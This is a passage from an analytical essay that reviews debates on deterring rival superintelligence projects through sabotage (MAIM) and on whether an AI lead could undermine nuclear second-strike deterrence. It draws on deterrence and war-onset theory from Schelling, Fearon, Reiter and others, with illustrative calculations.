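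Current norms are another obstacle. As Wildeford and Delaney observed, governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that Rehman and colleagues mistook self-defence for aggression when they called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Both countries would have to change their view, though. If the attacker alone saw its sabotage as self-defence, the victim would respond as it would to any other attack.

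Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, later estimated the probability of each step in the argument, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that China's attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent.

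Delaney's figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China carries out effective sabotage and the United States does not back down. This outcome, a confrontation that the two sides have no agreed way to end, is about two-thirds as likely as the threat working as intended. These are one person's estimates, but anyone more confident that China would act should also be more worried about this outcome, unless they are equally confident that Washington would back down.

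Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurred the difference between predicting MAIM and recommending it. In his later review, Delaney thought it did both. Someone can predict the threats without recommending them. Whether to recommend them depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to learn to control superintelligence with and without the extra time the threats might provide, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated.

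### Whether the threat would deter

A state might be willing to attack and still fail to deter its rival. David Abecassis examined this problem in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He drew on general work about deterrence, including Mazarr's, for a list of seven conditions:

- the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line
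- the state making the threat can monitor that line
- it can communicate the line clearly
- it has the capability to carry out the threat
- it has the will to do so
- the cost it threatens is greater than what the rival stands to gain
- the rival responds to costs and benefits

The sixth condition worried him because the prize is so large. A state can deter a rival by denial, convincing it that its action will fail, or by punishment, making it regret the action even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which is usually steadier. Abecassis thought sabotage would only cause delay, because developers can recover earlier work and an attacker is unlikely to reach all of their hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected.

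In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen sabotage halt a project, though he admitted his sample was limited. These exercises were calmer than the war game Katzke and Futerman cited, which involved open conflict, but the threat of sabotage did not keep anyone from racing in either case.

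Rehman and colleagues made a simpler objection. A state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, and so does a state that ignores the threat and is attacked, so the state has nothing to lose by bidding for dominance. Suppose that an ordinary AI programme is worth 1 to a state, a successful bid for dominance 1.5, and no programme 0. If restraint means closing the programme, restraint is worth 0, and bidding is better as long as it has any chance of success.

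Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to this, which is to tie the threat to especially dangerous methods such as a recursion. A state that avoids those methods keeps its ordinary programme, which is worth 1, while a state that uses them may lose everything. In the example, the threat deters the bid if sabotage has more than a one in three chance of stopping it. If a successful bid is worth 10, however, that chance must exceed 90 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that superintelligence would bring total dominance, which is a reason both to expect states to attack and to doubt that the threat of attack will deter a bid.

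Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM can be useful even if it does not deter. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend money protecting its projects, which would leave less for research. If it refused to negotiate even after several rounds of escalating sabotage, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps". They doubted that any state would race if it faced such a response. But if one did, its rivals would have to choose between giving in and launching a much larger attack. Abecassis expected that pressure to push MAIM from denial towards punishment, with attacks on targets outside AI and a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

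### Where the red line would be

A recursion is an awkward red line because it has no clear beginning. AI systems can take over research a little at a time, so a state can approach the line without taking any step that would justify an attack. This tactic is known as salami slicing. Abecassis added that an AI which is better at general programming is usually better at AI research too, and that even its developers cannot predict how much better. If the final stage were very fast, a rival might detect the recursion too late.

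Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections give months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. Delaney broadly agreed but noted that this range happens to suit their argument. If progress is much faster, China may not react in time, and if it is much slower, the United States may never get far enough ahead for China to feel threatened. Mazarr expects slow progress, with superintelligence arriving in thousands of small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, the missing red line matters less, because no single step would leave either side unable to defend itself against the other.

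Red lines may not need to be precise. Delaney gave the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably fly more aggressively if it were sure nothing would. The comparison is limited because NATO can see the aircraft. A state can keep its red line vague, but it can't enforce the line without knowing how far its rival has progressed.

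Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis thought this was circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs a working threat to get the inspections. The state could escape the circle by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but this would be hard to distinguish from blackmail. He preferred to set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. An earlier line would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and add formal inspections later, and agree that better transparency would make earlier red lines possible.

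### The hair trigger

Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other's AI projects "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and eventually misread what it saw. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, likewise argues that MAIM depends on observing a rival's progress and that this is harder than the idea's inventors admit.

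Even good intelligence could lead to frequent mistakes, because real bids for dominance are presumably rare. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is making a bid, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids but also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of harmless programmes. Only about 32 per cent of alarms would then be correct. With the 20 per cent threshold from the earlier example, a rational state would still attack after every alarm. If two states watched each other like this, the chance that at least one of them would attack a harmless programme in that year would be about 18 per cent. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 10 per cent to 1, that chance would fall to about 2 per cent. The proposal therefore needs its transparency measures from the start, because the threat is far more dangerous without them.

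False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does gains less by holding back. If sabotage works half the time and a successful bid is worth 1.5, a state should hold back when the false alarm rate is 10 per cent but bid when it exceeds 35 per cent.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, claiming that MAIM has no equilibrium. This is too strong as a general claim, because every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random. There is a related puzzle, though. If the threat deterred every bid, every alarm would be false, and no state would have a reason to act on one. But if states ignored alarms, bidding would be worthwhile again. In the example, the threat remains credible only because 5 per cent of rivals would bid regardless. If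 only 1 per cent would, about 8 per cent of alarms would be correct, and a state with a threshold of 20 per cent would ignore them.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility and miscalculation are problems with racing to superintelligence rather than with MAIM. States would be tempted to attack each other's projects even without MAIM, and they would do so more recklessly without agreed warnings and channels for talks. This argument is persuasive if the temptation exists anyway, but Mazarr sees little sign of it so far. By his account, American leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no imminent defeat. If he is right, openly planning for sabotage could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and make their own societies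 more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience.

### MAIM in Schelling's terms

MAIM improves two of the quantities in Schelling's general rule. It lowers the value of racing alone, because the bid may fail, and it makes waiting less dangerous, because a side that finds its rival racing can still sabotage it. The improvement can be large. In the earlier example, peace is worth 1, racing alone 0.5, a mutual race 0, and waiting while the rival races −4.5. Suppose that successful sabotage leaves the racing side with 0 and the waiting side with 1, and ignore retaliation and false alarms for now.

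| Chance that sabotage stops a bid | Value of racing alone | Value of waiting while the rival races | Chance of a racing rival that a side can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | −4.5 | 10% |
| 25% | 0.375 | −3.125 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.75 | 30% |
| 75% | 0.125 | −0.375 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.45 | Any |

If sabotage is more than about 82 per cent likely to work, a side does better to wait even when it is certain that its rival is racing, so the fear of coming second gives it no reason to race. Unreliable sabotage helps much less. Abecassis doubts whether sabotage can do more than delay a project, so the upper rows may be closer to the truth.

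MAIM raises *P*, the chance that a side will attack when it ought to wait. Watching more closely for a recursion brings more mistaken attacks, as with Schelling's warning systems. With the intelligence agencies described above, and sabotage that works half the time, a state would stop 45 per cent of real bids. It could tolerate about a 26 per cent chance that its rival was racing, up from 10 per cent, but it would also attack one harmless programme in ten. Mistaken sabotage would usually be less disastrous than mistaken nuclear war, unless the victim's response led to nuclear war.

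A state that fears sabotage will want to hide or protect its projects, and this can start a spiral. Its rival then has less warning and must act on weaker evidence, which gives the state more reason to hide. Wildeford and Delaney described an American policy of deliberately fortifying projects, concealing their progress and promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. They called it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. The commenter who defended MAIM agreed that such a policy was plausible but thought it would be destabilising.

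How much of this danger is worth accepting depends on how bad it would be to come second. If coming second were no worse than being struck first in Schelling's original example, the race would already be much less frightening, and threats of sabotage would add the risk of mistaken attacks.

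## The view that no AI lead can disarm a nuclear rival

Most of the fear of coming second rests on the belief that the loser could not hit back. A nuclear power that loses its missile silos in a surprise attack can still retaliate from its submarines, but Tan wrote that in the race to AGI "there is no credible threat of a second strike". A state that has fallen behind has no AI in reserve to punish the leader with.

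One answer is that the state already has a nuclear second strike, and losing a race to AGI does not remove any of its warheads. The leader may have better software, factories and drones, but it may lose its own cities if it tries to conquer the loser. Tan rules this out by assuming that the loser keeps almost nothing, and his critics dispute that assumption.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, thought that whether nuclear deterrence survives AGI matters more than who wins the race. If it survives, the winner will not rule the world. If it doesn't, governments will take desperate risks to keep their arsenals usable, which will put everyone in grave danger whoever wins.

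### Fearon's argument

The political scientist James Fearon argued in detail that deterrence would survive. His chapter in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, starts from Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state could now destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The size of armies and economies has mattered much less since then. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 per cent of China's. Without nuclear weapons, it would be nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With them, it is quite secure against invasion, and America's advantage of thousands of warheads has not stopped it from building more.

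Fearon compared contests between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Contests between nuclear powers are more like auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent. On this view, AGI might make a country much stronger without helping it much in a contest with a nuclear rival.

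An AI lead would change this only if it let the leader destroy a rival's weapons before the rival could use them, or intercept nearly all of them after launch. Fearon complained that debates about such powers resemble Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because someone can always answer an objection by supposing that AGI has another ability. He admitted that he had no answer if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubted that nuclear weapons would then be among the five worst problems.

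He therefore looked for things that even a superintelligence could not do. It cannot break the laws of physics. It cannot foresee which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It also cannot predict exactly how an event involving thousands of interacting people and machines will turn out, because nobody could collect all the information it would need.

To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker must destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons stores at roughly the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target, so Fearon could not see how AGI would reliably estimate the chance of success.

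Sinking all of a rival's submarines is difficult even if the attacker is very likely to sink each one. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each. If these chances are independent, at least one submarine will escape about 40 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, at least one will still escape nearly 10 per cent of the time. The chances may not be independent, since a new sensor that finds one submarine might find them all. But a flaw in the sensor could also hide all of them, and the attacker might not discover the flaw until the rival retaliated.

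The defender can use decoys, many of them cheap, to make its weapons harder to find, and it can put the weapons where the attacker will struggle to reach them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that countries worried that their missile submarines might become detectable at sea could keep them in lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. A cyberattack that cut the defender's communications would help only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

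Fearon thought a perfect defence even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the number of objects a shield has to track. Even a shield that stopped every missile would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Fearon saw no reason why they could not bring in small nuclear devices. This is a good argument that deterrence would survive, but a world in which nuclear powers hide bombs in each other's cities would be frightening.

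Fearon was more worried about what AGI would let individuals and small groups do. If it let any individual design and release a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. It could also help small groups spread propaganda until citizens trusted nobody and governments could not get them to act together. He thought the United States and China might cooperate against AI-designed weapons of mass destruction, as the superpowers did against nuclear proliferation. But the same biology has enormous peaceful uses, which would make forbidden work hard to detect.

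### Submarines and mobile launchers

Those who expect AI to disarm nuclear powers usually point to particular technologies. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state has overwhelming cyberweapons or drones but its rivals can still retaliate, from a "strategic monopoly", in which its rivals can't retaliate. The monopoly might come from sensors that reveal submarines, AI that locates every mobile launcher, or a shield against missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons might destroy nuclear weapons and command posts unusually fast.

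Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined these possibilities in a *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and mutual assured destruction, and at greater length in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They regard submarines as the hardest target. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. But each submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one would gain very little.

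Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation rated the attacker's chances higher in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). He proposed a dense network of radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, and other satellites that use laser pulses to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface when the sky is clear. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. He expected AI to make all this cheap enough to build on a huge scale.

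Specialists in submarine warfare are more sceptical. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. The only real improvement he found was the use of AI to process sounds from listening devices, and it was incremental. Stefanick (2025) argued that protections for missile submarines would very likely improve faster than threats to them, and that the submarines should remain reliable for at least 20 years. Neither forecast can rule out an invention that nobody has thought of yet. But Pimpale's satellites are a known idea, and cheaper sensors will not solve the problem if the signal is too faint.

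According to Winter-Levy, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But it never tracked them well enough to destroy them all at once. A state's submarines can therefore be vulnerable for years without its whole deterrent being at risk, especially if it also has other weapons.

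Mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry nuclear missiles and hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, look more vulnerable. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them, and it can learn what they look like because governments parade them through their capitals. The attacker doesn't need an exact position, since it could use nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. If AI halves the radius of that area, the attacker has a quarter as much ground to cover.

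Lalwani listed several countermeasures, including nets over long stretches of road, dummy launchers and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Most of these do not require advanced AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may help the side that is hiding by making deception more effective. Russia and China both rely on mobile launchers and the United States has none, so AI that could find them would worry Moscow and Beijing more than Washington.

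Shanahan warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that reliably located submarines could weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate. Losing that confidence can do harm even if every submarine would survive, because a nervous government may put its forces on higher alert.

### Command systems

An attacker might try to stop the order to use nuclear weapons instead of hunting for the weapons themselves. The American command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Winter-Levy thought cyberattacks were the most plausible way for AI to threaten such networks, and also the hardest to judge. The intruder would have to stay inside the network undetected, since discovery could look like the start of a nuclear attack. It could test its software only on a model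 of the network, built with little knowledge of the real one.

Killing a country's leaders or cutting off their communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

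Goldstein and Salib expected frightened governments to go further. They might let more officers order a launch, in case drones killed the president, or set their missiles to fire unless somebody sent a coded signal at regular intervals. A weak state could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile where it was stored, which no missile shield could prevent. Any of these steps might preserve deterrence, but they would also make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely, so an AI lead could make everyone less safe without disarming anybody. Winter-Levy pointed out that milder precautions have the same drawback, since a nuclear missile on a fast-moving truck is more likely to have an accident.

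### The price of a shield

Pimpale's economic argument matters most for missile defence. An interceptor has to hit a target travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the target's whole flight may last less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy cited a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

Pimpale argued that deterrence has survived so far because missile defense is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI let the leader build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defender would have the advantage. The leader could then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, which the United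 States considered doing in the 1980s but rejected because of the expense.

Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. He expects AI to cut military costs by a factor of ten, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million and make the exchange even. Bringing it down to $100,000 would require a factor of a hundred. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and components. He argues that much of the price of components is itself research and testing. An instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

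Decoys would raise the leader's costs. Suppose each missile releases ten cheap decoys that look the same as the warhead to the shield's sensors. The leader then needs at least 11 interceptors per missile, which cost $1.1 million even at Pimpale's low price and $11 million at the price his forecast implies. The leader could avoid this by hitting missiles before they release their decoys, or it might be so rich by then that it could afford an unfavorable cost ratio. Either way, its rivals would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and would have time to respond.

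Pimpale's longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gave other reasons to think the danger is limited. He argued that only the United States and China could plausibly attempt such a strike, and that alliances might force them to disarm several countries at once. He thought it most feasible as a surprise attack in peacetime, when most of the target's weapons are in known places. Fearon considered a premeditated strike unlikely. He thought improved first-strike prospects were more likely to feed reciprocal fears in a crisis.

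### The time to attack and the time to defend

Every countermeasure in these arguments takes time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's new Columbia-class missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly speeds up research, an attacker might find a way to defeat such a system faster than its owner can change it.

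*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that rivals have kept their ability to retaliate only because military technology changed slowly. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike. Winter-Levy accepted that dangerous windows could open if AI gave one state new weapons faster than others could adapt. A state could open such a window unnoticed just by improving its analysis of existing intelligence.

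The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built models of a contest in which timing decides everything. They were studying what they called the polarity problem, which is whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. In their simplest model two AGIs appear one after the other. The first prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

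attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AGI is behind the first. The time each AGI takes to develop drops out, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

In their example, the attack takes 100 units of time, the defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. If the units are days, the defender is ready on day 101, one day too late, although it can build a defence twice as fast as its rival can build an attack. Suppose both AGIs now have fewer resources, so each task takes 50% longer. The attack takes 150 days, and the defence is ready on day 126 (51 + 75). The defender now survives with 24 days to spare, because scarcity lengthened both tasks but not the lag.

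The same inequality applies loosely to nuclear forces. A nuclear power doesn't need its own AGI to start defending itself, so its lag is the time it takes to notice the threat. Suppose the leader needs 60 months to build a network that can track every mobile launcher and submarine, and its rival notices after 12. If nets and decoys are enough and take six months, the rival is ready after 18 months, well before the network is. If the rival needs a new class of submarine that takes 11 years, as the first Columbia will, it is ready after 144 months and the leader has a seven-year window. All of these figures except the 11 years are illustrative. Much therefore depends on whether the quick, low-tech defenses are good enough.

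The model's simplicity is a serious limitation here. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein had cyberattacks between AGIs in mind, where one success might disable an opponent for good, and they doubted that their model suited anything like a conventional war. It also assumes that an attacker who can win will attack. They relaxed this in a second model, where the attacker weighs success, worth *W*, against the chance of failure, worth *F*, and the value *N* of leaving its rival alone. It attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above

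(*N* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

If failure is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough to justify an attack. Nuclear retaliation makes failure far worse. Suppose, again for illustration, that a successful attack is worth 10 (*W*) and not attacking is worth 1 (*N*). If failure is worth 0, the attacker needs a chance of success of more than 10 per cent. If failure brings a full nuclear reply worth −1,000, the attacker needs a chance of more than 99 per cent.

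Nuclear strategists disagree about how bad a partial failure would be. Many academics think an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still be a disaster, because the remaining 10 per cent could devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If AI reduced the expected retaliation so much that failure was worth −50, the attacker in the example would need only an 85 per cent chance of success. Better AI could therefore tempt a government that favours damage limitation to attack long before it would tempt one that considers even limited retaliation a disaster.

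The attacker's leaders would also have to believe the estimate. Lalwani asked what a president would do if an adviser told him that an AI had found all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to order the launch of hundreds or thousands of warheads based on a system that nobody had been able to test. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for some years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

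### Mazarr on gradual and uneven progress

Mazarr doubts that the lead will be sudden enough to open such a window, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps. Many of the benefits will take years to appear, because scientists have to check discoveries and factories have to produce goods. He thinks cause and effect in some fields, including biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex and random for great intelligence to bring proportionate results. He also expects developers to need new training methods and new ways of linking chips, which would create several routes to progress and make it more uneven.

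The unevenness helps the defender because a disarming strike must succeed against submarines, launchers, silos and command posts at the same time. An attacker who is excellent against one of these targets but mediocre against another still faces retaliation. Gradual progress is less reassuring, because the danger depends on how fast the lead grows compared with how fast the rival adapts. A lead that took five years to build would look gradual to most people, but five years is not enough time for a country to build a new submarine.

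Mazarr grants that a single profound threshold in AI development would change his conclusion. His earlier objection to MAIM, that a state with superintelligence could block an attack, is hard to reconcile with his view that AI will advance gradually.

### What nuclear threats do not cover

Even if the sceptics are right that every nuclear power would keep its second strike, a state can credibly threaten to use it only over something it might risk its cities for. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States. A country with AGI might win a series of proxy wars against a nuclear rival without ever giving it a good enough reason to launch. If the United States lost the race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but this would do little to reassure its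 allies in Asia, because it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

The loser's situation would then be bad but not hopeless. In the earlier example based on Schelling's rule, a side that expects to lose 49.5 by coming second can tolerate only a 1 per cent chance that its rival is racing. If its arsenal protects its territory and government, so that it loses only influence and wealth, the loss might be 2, and it could tolerate a 20 per cent chance.

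Economic subordination is hard to deter because no government would start a nuclear war over a rival's cheaper or better products. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight and still cannot make it do what they want on issues it cares about. He concluded that wealth gives limited power over a nuclear state. That seems right, but few governments would be content to keep their independence the way North Korea has.

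Covert subversion gives the victim no clear moment to respond and perhaps no known culprit. Fearon called it fanciful to suppose that AGI could quickly make most people believe whatever its owner wanted, and expected its propaganda to increase distrust instead. This may underrate the danger to deterrence, because an attacker might need to blackmail or deceive only a few people in the chain of command. Fearon admitted that he was not sure what anyone could do about that.

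A state with an AI lead might also never attack. It could instead spend ten years launching satellites and interceptors, each step legal and defensible, until its rival's missiles no longer threatened it. The rival would have to threaten nuclear war over some satellites while its missiles could still get through, or wait for a more serious provocation, by which time its missiles could no longer back up the threat.

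## Whether frightened states attack first

A government whose missiles will soon stop deterring its rival has a reason to attack before then. Governments have been in roughly this position before, and how often they attacked depends on whether they feared an imminent attack, which makes striking first preemptive, or a rival's growing strength, which makes it preventive.

### Three preemptive wars

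In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 to see which were preemptive. He counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. He found three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War.

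Reiter's explanation was largely political. A government that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies' support, so it may do better to wait even if the military case for striking is strong. On the morning of October 6, 1973, Israel's leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. They decided not to strike first, partly because they expected to need American help and did not want to be blamed for starting the war. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, cites this decision as a case in which political drawbacks outweighed a considerable military advantage. In Schelling's terms, blame lowers the value of striking, so a side can tolerate more suspicion before it attacks.

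The political scientist Richard Betts suggested another reason in an essay with the same title, *Striking First* (2003). Governments can rarely tell whether an enemy is mobilising to attack or because it is frightened itself. Betts thought only Israel's attack in 1967 was clearly justified, because Israel could not defend its narrow territory by waiting or keep its reservists away from their jobs for long without wrecking its economy. He thought China's fear in 1950 was almost certainly mistaken, because American forces would not have attacked China after reaching its border. So at least one of the three wars probably grew out of a false alarm, which is what Schelling worried about.

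Reiter's count is reassuring, but it measures how wars start, rather than how often frightened governments attack. Measuring that would also require counting the crises in which governments were afraid but waited, such as October 1973, and including them would make preemption look even rarer. But a low rate is less comforting if a single failure could mean nuclear war. Betts pointed out that American bombers were on a hair trigger during the Cuban missile crisis, which could have turned out like 1914 or worse.

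### First-strike advantage as a cause of war

Preemptive attacks may also be rare because the danger was never what theorists imagined. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) started from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. If two sides roughly agree on each other's chances of winning, they could divide whatever is in dispute according to those chances and avoid the losses of war. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stops them from making such a deal, not just that each has something to gain by fighting.

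A first-strike advantage can stop them, because each side may be tempted to break the deal. Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. A wins a war with probability *p*f if it attacks first and *p*s if B does, and the war costs them *c*A and *c*B. A will keep to a settlement only if its share is above *p*f − *c*A, and B only if A's share is below *p*s + *c*B. No settlement satisfies both if

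*p*f − *p*s > *c*A + *c*B

As an illustration, suppose two sides, A and B, are evenly matched and war would leave each worse off by 15 per cent of the prize's value. If striking first gives no advantage, any settlement that gives A between 35 and 65 per cent of the prize will hold. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning to 60 per cent, only settlements that give A between 45 and 55 per cent will hold. If it raises the chance to 70 per cent, none will. Both sides would still rather split the prize evenly than fight, but neither could trust the other not to strike first.

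Fearon doubted that this extreme case had ever caused a war. European leaders in 1914 seem to have exaggerated the advantage of striking first, but they did not reason that one side was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. They had all lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. Even during the crisis, they worried about the military need to go first only late, and they weighed it against the political drawbacks. Fearon thought a first-strike advantage mattered mainly because it left less room for a settlement, so that a few threatening moves were enough to commit both sides to war.

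"Offensive advantage" can also mean other things, some of which may not make war more likely. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, a government that cares mostly about survival has more reason to avoid fighting. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), Fearon tested the broader belief that wars are more common when attackers have the advantage and found only mixed support for it.

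He found the assurance game even less convincing as an explanation of war. He thought it far-fetched that two governments would fail to avoid war by talking if coordination were their only problem. But governments usually also have the private doubts that Baliga and Sjöström later studied.

### Shifting power as a cause of war

Fearon considered preventive motives more common and more important than preemptive ones. He quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". The usual explanation is that a declining state attacks now because it expects to be attacked later. Fearon thought this incomplete. A rising state that is still weak has every reason to buy off its rival, and he asked what prevents it from doing so.

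His answer was that a rising state cannot bind itself. In his model, A makes a demand in each period, and B either accepts or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is *p*1 in the first period and rises to *p*2 from the second period onwards. Both sides value each period at a fraction δ of the one before. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, and B knows this from the start. The most A can offer in the first period is everything in dispute, for that period only. B will attack at once if

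δ*p*2 − *p*1 > *c*B(1 − δ)²

The left side grows with the shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost of war to B. (The condition assumes that A's later demand does not exceed everything in dispute.)

Suppose that δ is 0.9, that control of everything in dispute is worth 1 in each period, and that war reduces B's payoff by 2. Permanent control is then worth 10. If the two sides are evenly matched now, attacking is worth 3 to B. If A's chance of winning is about to rise to 70 per cent, accepting A's offer is worth at most 1.9 to B, so B attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 55 per cent, accepting can be worth as much as 3.25, so A can offer enough to prevent an attack. B attacks if A's chance will rise above a threshold of just under 58 per cent.

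The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 per cent in four steps of five points, A can compensate B at every step, so B never attacks. Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power also cause the preemptive wars that Fearon had treated separately. A surprise attack creates such a shift because striking first suddenly makes a state stronger.

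Fearon's model is gloomier than the burglar's problem for two reasons. Each side understands the other's motives perfectly, so reassurance about intentions does nothing. And B fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, though it never expects to be attacked. Fearon's example was the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had a powerful hold over American oil supplies, even though it would not have invaded the United States.

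German leaders had a similar fear in 1914. They expected Russia's army to keep growing, which would let Russia press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Germany could not have relied on a Russian promise of restraint, because Austria would have had to put up with Russian pressure once Russia was strong enough to apply it. Fearon did not think this fear produced the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them much more willing to risk war. The war that Reiter counted as preemptive therefore had a preventive motive as well.

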